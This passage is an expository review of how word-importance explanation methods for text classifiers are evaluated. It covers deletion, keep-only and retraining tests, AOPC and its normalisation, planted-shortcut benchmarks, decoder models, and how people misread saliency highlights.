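The methods measure different things, so ranking them requires a test that doesn't favour one method, which is hard to build. Most tests, like the methods, remove words and run the classifier on what is left, so they also depend on a choice of removal rule, unit and context. A method tends to do best on a test that uses the same removal rule, unit and context.

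### The formulas and their assumptions

Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted label on the full text x, and let T be the set of words that a method scores highest. The deletion test is then p(x) − p(x without T), as before, and the keep-only test is its counterpart:

keep-only test = p(x) − p(T alone)

A good explanation scores high on the deletion test and low on the keep-only test. A negative keep-only score means the classifier is more confident with the few kept words than with the whole text.

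The result depends on the size of T, so researchers usually average over several sizes. Hase and colleagues delete or keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Others delete the words one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, and average the fall over all N steps. This average is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ_k [p(x) − p(x without the top k words)]

Deleting in the opposite order, from the lowest score up, turns it into a keep-only test, and low values are then better.

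The tests' names and signs vary between papers, so it is safer to go by the formula. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reverses the sign of the keep-only test so that higher is better. The text of *Explanation Bias is a Product* describes sufficiency as removing the top tokens, but its formula keeps them.

The retraining test compares two classifiers:

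retraining test = accuracy with full texts − accuracy after training and testing on texts without their top q% of words

The deletion and keep-only tests assume that the classifier's output on an incomplete text reflects the missing evidence, not the gaps in the text. This assumption is riskiest in the keep-only test, where keeping 5% of a 20-word review leaves one word. The retraining test instead assumes that the new classifier learns to use the same evidence as the old one and that removing words doesn't create new clues. If a method removes the word that best supports each text's label, for example, the positive review "fun but slow" becomes "but slow" and the negative review "slow but fun" becomes "but fun". A new classifier can then learn that a leftover "slow" indicates a positive review.

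The deletion test can give odd results even when we know the classifier's output on every partial text, as we do for "not bad overall". The table shows how far the probability of "positive" is below its original 0.88 after each deletion.

| Order of deletion | One word deleted | Two deleted | Three deleted | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, overall, bad | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| not, bad, overall | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
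| bad, not, overall | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| overall, not, bad | 0 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Ranking the words by their leave-one-out scores of +5, +3 and 0 gives the order in the second row. The order in the first row does better on the test, although it ranks "overall", which has no effect on the classifier's output, above "bad". It does better because "bad" stays in the text without "not" for one step longer.

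In the keep-only test, the best single word to keep is "overall", which leaves the probability at 0.50, compared with 0.27 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". The best pair is "not bad", at 0.88. Because the best pair doesn't include the best single word, no ranking of the three words can give the best result at both sizes.

Sarpong and Commey list another test, which checks whether the scores sum to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on the reference. Shapley values always pass because they satisfy efficiency. A method that gave all 2 points of log-odds to "overall" would also pass.

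### When the test copies the method

When the deletion test removes a single word, the fall in probability is that word's leave-one-out score. No method can then beat leave-one-out if the test and leave-one-out remove words in the same way. Pham and colleagues showed how much this matters by repeating the test that had favoured input marginalisation. They again removed up to 20% of the words and measured the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. In one version they deleted the words, and in the other they replaced each word with BERT's top suggestion, as in the original study.

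| Dataset and test | Marginalisation | Padding token | Unknown-word token | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, words replaced | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

Marginalisation is the worst of the four methods when the test deletes words and the best when BERT replaces them. Leave-one-out is the best on the deletion test on both datasets, but the worst on the replacement test on SST-2. The winners were the same when RoBERTa suggested the replacement words instead of BERT.

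Predictable words probably explain part of the reversal. Marginalisation gives "hot" in "hot air balloons" a score near zero because BERT can guess it. In the replacement test, BERT's top suggestion for the gap is "hot" again, so neither the text nor the probability changes. A method that ranks "hot" highly therefore wastes a step, whether or not the classifier depends on the word. Neither marginalisation nor the test can detect that the classifier depends on a word BERT can guess, so marginalisation can score well on the test despite missing such words.

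The original study's result was reproducible, but it supported a narrower conclusion than the one published. Pham and colleagues point out that the keep-only test has the same weakness in principle, because it must also replace the missing words with something.

### Retraining

To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues ran the retraining test on SST-2. They removed each text's highest-scored words from the training and test data, trained five new classifiers and averaged their accuracy. Accuracy with the full texts was 92.62%, and lower accuracy after removal means the method found more of the useful words. The table also includes LIME and a version of LIME that fills its gaps with words predicted by BERT.

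| Method that chose the words | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 89.22 | 87.75 | 85.62 |
| Leave-one-out | 74.59 | 68.94 | 67.89 |
| Marginalisation | 76.22 | 70.07 | 66.54 |
| LIME | 75.51 | 75.30 | 77.45 |
| LIME with BERT's suggestions | 73.99 | 72.22 | 70.82 |

All four methods did far better than random choice at finding useful words. The difference between leave-one-out and marginalisation was statistically significant only at 10%, where leave-one-out was ahead (p = 0.037). Pham and colleagues compared the two six times, three with deletion and three with BERT's replacements. If there were no real difference and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the six p-values would still fall below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. The results are therefore good evidence that marginalisation has no large advantage, but weak evidence that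 leave-one-out is better.

Accuracy rose from 75.30% to 77.45% when LIME removed more words, even though the texts then contained less information. Leftover clues of the "but slow" kind may explain the rise. If so, a method that removes the evidence for a label very thoroughly could do worse on this test than a less accurate method.

### Human highlights

Pham and colleagues also compared each method's scores with the words that people had marked as evidence for the label. For each method, they highlighted every word that scored above a threshold, using the best threshold for that method. The table gives the Jaccard index between these highlights and the human ones.

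| Method | SST | e-SNLI, at least two annotators | e-SNLI, all three annotators | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalisation | 0.238 | 0.332 | 0.281 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.276 | 0.342 | 0.341 | 0.089 |

Leave-one-out agreed better than marginalisation with the words people had marked on all three datasets. On SST, marginalisation was slightly more precise, as people had marked 51% of the words it highlighted, compared with 48% for leave-one-out. But it found only 52% of the words people had marked, while leave-one-out found 61%. Marginalisation highlights fewer words, partly because its scores are smaller.

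The choice of thresholds may exaggerate the gap between the two methods on MultiRC. The average score there was 0.02 for marginalisation and 0.09 for leave-one-out, but the lowest threshold Pham and colleagues tried was 0.05. Both methods did best at that threshold, so a lower one might have helped marginalisation. MultiRC's annotators also marked whole sentences, which suits methods that highlight many words.

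Human highlights are an incomplete standard even for plausibility. If annotators leave evidence unmarked, a method loses points for finding it. DeYoung and colleagues found that the original highlights in one set of film reviews did not necessarily cover all the evidence, and collected more complete ones for part of the data.

### More natural texts for LIME

Deleting one word hardly affects a classifier, but LIME deletes half the words on average, so replacing the deleted words with natural substitutes could help it more. Pham and colleagues filled each gap in LIME's partial texts with BERT's top suggestion, because averaging over many suggestions would have been too slow. They used 1,000 partial texts per review.

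As the retraining table shows, this improved LIME at every level, by 1.5 points at 10%, 3.1 at 20% and 6.6 at 30%. It also helped when BERT replaced the removed words in the retraining test, but by only 0.1 points at 30%. Training BERT further on SST-2 before using it for suggestions sometimes helped a little more.

BERT's suggestions did not improve LIME's agreement with human highlights on SST. The Jaccard index was 0.319 for ordinary LIME and 0.317 with the suggestions. This is compatible with the retraining result, because the retraining test measures how useful the removed words were to a new classifier, and people may highlight different words.

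Leave-one-out and LIME show the difference between the two tests even more clearly, because each method wins one test. LIME agreed more with the human highlights (0.319 against 0.276), but with 20% of the words removed, leave-one-out lowered the accuracy of the retrained classifiers by 6.4 points more than LIME did. Neither test can establish which words the original classifier used.

### Searching for the best result

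If a good explanation is simply one that does well on the deletion or keep-only test, LIME and gradients are unnecessary, because a program can try many sets of words and keep the one with the best result. Hase and colleagues compared several such searches with existing methods on six datasets, typically allowing each method 1,000 passes through the network per explanation.

The random search draws sets of the right size at random and keeps the best. The parallel local search starts from ten random sets. From each, it repeatedly proposes a similar set that it has not tried before and moves to it only if the result is better, until the budget runs out.

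The table shows results for BERT in percentage points of probability. In each cell, the first number is for an ordinary classifier and the second is for one trained on both complete and incomplete texts. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, each about a passage, and the researchers removed words only from the passage.

| Method | SNLI: keep-only (lower is better) | SNLI: deletion (higher is better) | BoolQ: keep-only | BoolQ: deletion |
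|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 / 32.9 | 34.0 / 43.2 | 20.8 / 9.1 | 16.8 / 12.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 / 27.1 | 82.2 / 75.3 | 2.2 / −1.6 | 52.0 / 36.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 / 15.4 | 87.4 / 84.6 | −0.6 / −2.5 | 55.8 / 31.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 / 14.2 | 88.0 / 86.2 | −1.2 / −3.5 | 72.8 / 47.8 |

Local search won every keep-only comparison in the main results, which cover five of the datasets, and nine of the ten deletion comparisons. Its win over LIME is unsurprising because, unlike LIME, it optimises the quantity that the test measures. More surprisingly, a random search of a thousand guesses beat LIME in nine of ten keep-only comparisons, by up to 21.5 points, even though LIME used a thousand passes to learn about the classifier.

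Search also has drawbacks as an explanation. It returns a set of words for each size without scoring the individual words, and the set for one size need not contain the set for a smaller size. It also returns whichever words happen to score best on the test, so for "not bad overall", a search for the best single word to keep would return "overall".

The second number in each cell suggests that search was partly exploiting the classifier's behaviour on unfamiliar texts. With an ordinary classifier on SNLI, local search found small sets of words that gave the label slightly more probability than the whole text did. After the classifier was trained on incomplete texts, the best sets gave the label 14.2 points less probability than the whole text. Hase and colleagues argue that sets that push the confidence to 0 or 1 are easier to find when partial texts are unfamiliar. They therefore recommend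 search only for classifiers trained on incomplete texts. However, integrated gradients improved on both SNLI tests after this training, so results are not always better on the ordinary classifier.

### Planting the answer

None of these tests has a known correct answer to compare the methods against. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created one by planting words that decide the label, then checked whether each method ranked those words first. Developers want to find such shortcuts in practice. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10".

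The researchers used two collections of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They added new tokens to the vocabulary and defined three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one planted token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- Token in context: those tokens determine the label only if a third planted token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

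For each shortcut, they copied texts from the original data, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the labels by the shortcut's rule. The copies made the dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the label, so that the classifier could not rely on just one.

Next they tested whether the classifier had learned the rule, using new texts that all contained the shortcut. BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7%. A second classifier, trained only on the original data, scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in them predicted the label. The planted tokens must therefore have determined BERT's predictions. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the classifiers still did their normal task.

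The main measure is precision, the share of the k top-ranked tokens that were planted, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. The table gives the average over the three datasets.

| Method and settings | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
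| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients, from the mask token (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The simplest method, the size of the gradient, was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it usually found only one of the two tokens in a pair. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. A researcher who had tested only one network would have recommended the wrong method for the other.

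Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient instead of taking the norm cut the precision to about 0.42, probably because positive and negative entries cancel out. Integrated gradients on BERT averaged 0.12 for ordered pairs when they started from the padding token and explained the probability instead of the logit. LIME did better with 1,000 samples than with 100, but increasing the number to 3,000 helped little. It also did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than when it deleted them, which is the usual practice. Hase and colleagues, by contrast, found that the mask token disturbs BERT least.

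A method's results on an easy shortcut were a poor guide to its results on a harder one. Gradient times input had perfect precision for single tokens on the LSTM, but only 0.35 for tokens in context on IMDB. Precision also doesn't measure how far down the ranking a missed token is. For ordered pairs in the toxicity data, two versions of the gradient had nearly the same precision on the LSTM (0.56 and 0.60), but a reader would have to check 13 tokens with one and 21 with the other to find both planted tokens.

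These results are consistent with the finding that gradient norms hardly changed when other researchers randomised a classifier's top layers. Finding a shortcut only requires locating it, so a norm can help without showing which label a token supports.

Tests with planted cues have limits, some of which Bastings and colleagues acknowledge. The results come from one trained copy of each classifier, on English texts with two possible labels, and the study did not include methods designed to find interactions. The planted tokens determine the label every time, whereas a real cue, such as an actor's name, may only make a label more likely. The tokens are also new to the vocabulary, so a method might rank them highly because they are unusual. Adding a decoy token that is equally new but irrelevant to the label would help rule this out. A method that finds a planted cue may still miss subtler evidence,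 though missing the cue is a clear failure.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) continues this line of work, building on the finding that shortcuts can change what attention heads attend to and pass on. Its method identifies the heads involved and splits their output into a score for each token. The study compares how well these scores, LIME and integrated gradients detect shortcuts.

### Comparing two classifiers

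Researchers also use the deletion and keep-only tests as evidence that one classifier is easier to explain than another. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) argue that this comparison is invalid. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that made it, including Hase and colleagues' study.

Their example is a pair of models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model uses weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second uses 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both give an output of 1, and in both the weights are the correct importance scores. Deleting the inputs one by one, from the highest weight down, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The two explanations are equally accurate, but the second looks better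 because its model relies mostly on one input.

Interactions between words also change the range of possible results. If a model needs both of two words, deleting either one causes the full drop in its output, but if either word is enough, the first deletion has no effect. The best possible AOPC was 0.925 for a model that needed both words and 0.6 for an otherwise identical model that needed only one.

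Real classifiers differ just as much. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for one BERT classifier. A result of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each result by the lowest and highest values that any order of deletion can produce on that text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

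For "not bad overall", the lowest possible AOPC is 0.33 and the highest is 0.68, so the leave-one-out order has a normalised AOPC of (0.53 − 0.33) / (0.68 − 0.33) = 0.57.

Finding the exact limits is feasible only for short texts. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order word by word and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five was enough on most datasets and took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, required 1,000 for stable limits.

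Normalisation often changed the ranking of classifiers but seldom the ranking of methods. On long Yelp reviews, Kendall's τ between the keep-only rankings before and after normalisation was 0.47 for classifiers and 0.97 for methods. For the deletion rankings on AG-News, it was 0.25 for classifiers and 0.90 for methods. Comparisons of methods on a single classifier, which make up most of the evidence on word importance, are therefore fairly safe without normalisation.

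Dividing LIME's result by the best result the search found roughly applies this correction to Hase and colleagues' figures. On BoolQ, LIME's deletion result fell from 52.0 to 36.3 after training on incomplete texts, while the best result found fell from 72.8 to 47.8. LIME's share of the best result thus rose from 71% to 76%. On SNLI, its share fell from 93% to 87%. Much of LIME's apparent loss on BoolQ therefore comes from the drop in the best result, not from worse explanations.

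### How much text the test removes

A comparison between methods is fair only if the test removes the same amount of text for each. This is a problem when methods score different units, because the three best phrases in a review contain more words than the three best words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore counts the distinct tokens in the top phrases and allows methods that score words or pairs of words the same number. Its tests record only whether the label changes, so they miss any fall in probability that doesn't flip the label.

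A less obvious version of the problem affects a test by Zhao and Shan, which uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces the token's vector with zeros, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* measured this effect on IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got a keep-only result of 0.132 (higher is better), while integrated gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089. Only one method beat the random scores, and it kept 62 words.

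The paper's remedy, from January 2026, is to raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ_i s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens and s_i is the score of token i. Squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 lowers their average from 0.53 to 0.37 without changing their order. All methods then keep the same expected number of tokens. The researchers repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results.

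### Decoder models as classifiers

The same paper is one of the better sources on how far results from BERT carry over to decoder models, which generate text from left to right. It used Llama 3.1 and Mistral models with seven to eight billion parameters to classify texts by generating a label word.

The scores had a much smaller advantage once the test controlled how much text remained. On SST-2, every method beat random scores on the keep-only test with both models. On the deletion test, random scores beat all but one of the eight methods with one model and all eight with the other. Plain gradients did worse than random scores on the deletion test with both models, although a version of them had been nearly perfect at finding planted tokens in BERT. Across the experiments, the methods were better than random only when π was above about 0.5.

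It is unclear how much of this comes from the scores and how much from the test. The paper suggests that the models may need a lot of context to do the task, or that the methods put the top words in the wrong order. The removal rule could also be responsible. On BoolQ, one model's deletion result was above 1.5 for every method, although a value of 1 corresponds to replacing the whole input with zeros. Erasing part of the input therefore changed the output more than erasing all of it, which is hard to explain by lost evidence alone.

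The test measures change by comparing the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not only the label words. If a deletion makes the model more likely to begin its answer with "The", the result changes even if the model's preference between "positive" and "negative" stays the same. For a classifier, comparing only the label words would be more informative.

Removal rules also need adapting for GPT-2, which has no mask or padding token, so Edin and colleagues used its end-of-text token instead. They found that AOPC's limits vary between models, including GPT-2, so their warning about comparing models applies to decoders too. That warning is relevant to *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which deletes or keeps the top 10% to 50% of tokens to study how removing attention layers from language models affects the faithfulness of LIME and KernelSHAP scores. Removing layers may change how many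 words a model relies on, in which case a different result would not necessarily mean that the explanations had become better or worse.

The general problems with the tests follow from the formulas, so they also apply to decoders. The rankings of methods are much less likely to carry over. The best method for BERT was a poor choice for an LSTM, and with Llama 3.1 and Mistral on SST-2, most methods beat random scores on one of the two tests but not the other.

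### What readers see in the highlights

A score can pass every test and still mislead people who misread it. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded as if to show its importance. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so any consistent effect of the words themselves on the ratings had to come from the readers.

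The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect, as it should. But the same colour also received different ratings depending on other factors:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters, and then fell.
- Words in short sentences got higher ratings than words in long ones.
- Words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- Ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

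Some workers' comments show how this happened. One gave a strongly coloured full stop only a 3 because they were unsure why it would matter. Another gave "absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to have the third-darkest shade, although 3 is a low rating on this scale.

A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time. A third study used real integrated gradients scores with 60 new participants and again found an effect of word length. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports that the colour of the words next to the rated word also changed its rating. The shading of "bad" may therefore change how important "not" seems to a reader, and vice versa, even if the method scored each word separately.

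The effect of sentiment is the most worrying for anyone looking for faults in a classifier. Readers tend to give more weight to words that would have mattered to them, so they may overlook a highlighted full stop or name that the classifier should not be using. The effect also complicates studies in which people rate explanations, because the ratings depend partly on the words and the display.

Some of the distortion is avoidable. When Schuff and colleagues showed the scores as bars instead of coloured backgrounds, word length stopped influencing the ratings, presumably because longer words no longer had larger coloured areas. Adjusting the colours to offset the predicted errors reduced the drift over time.
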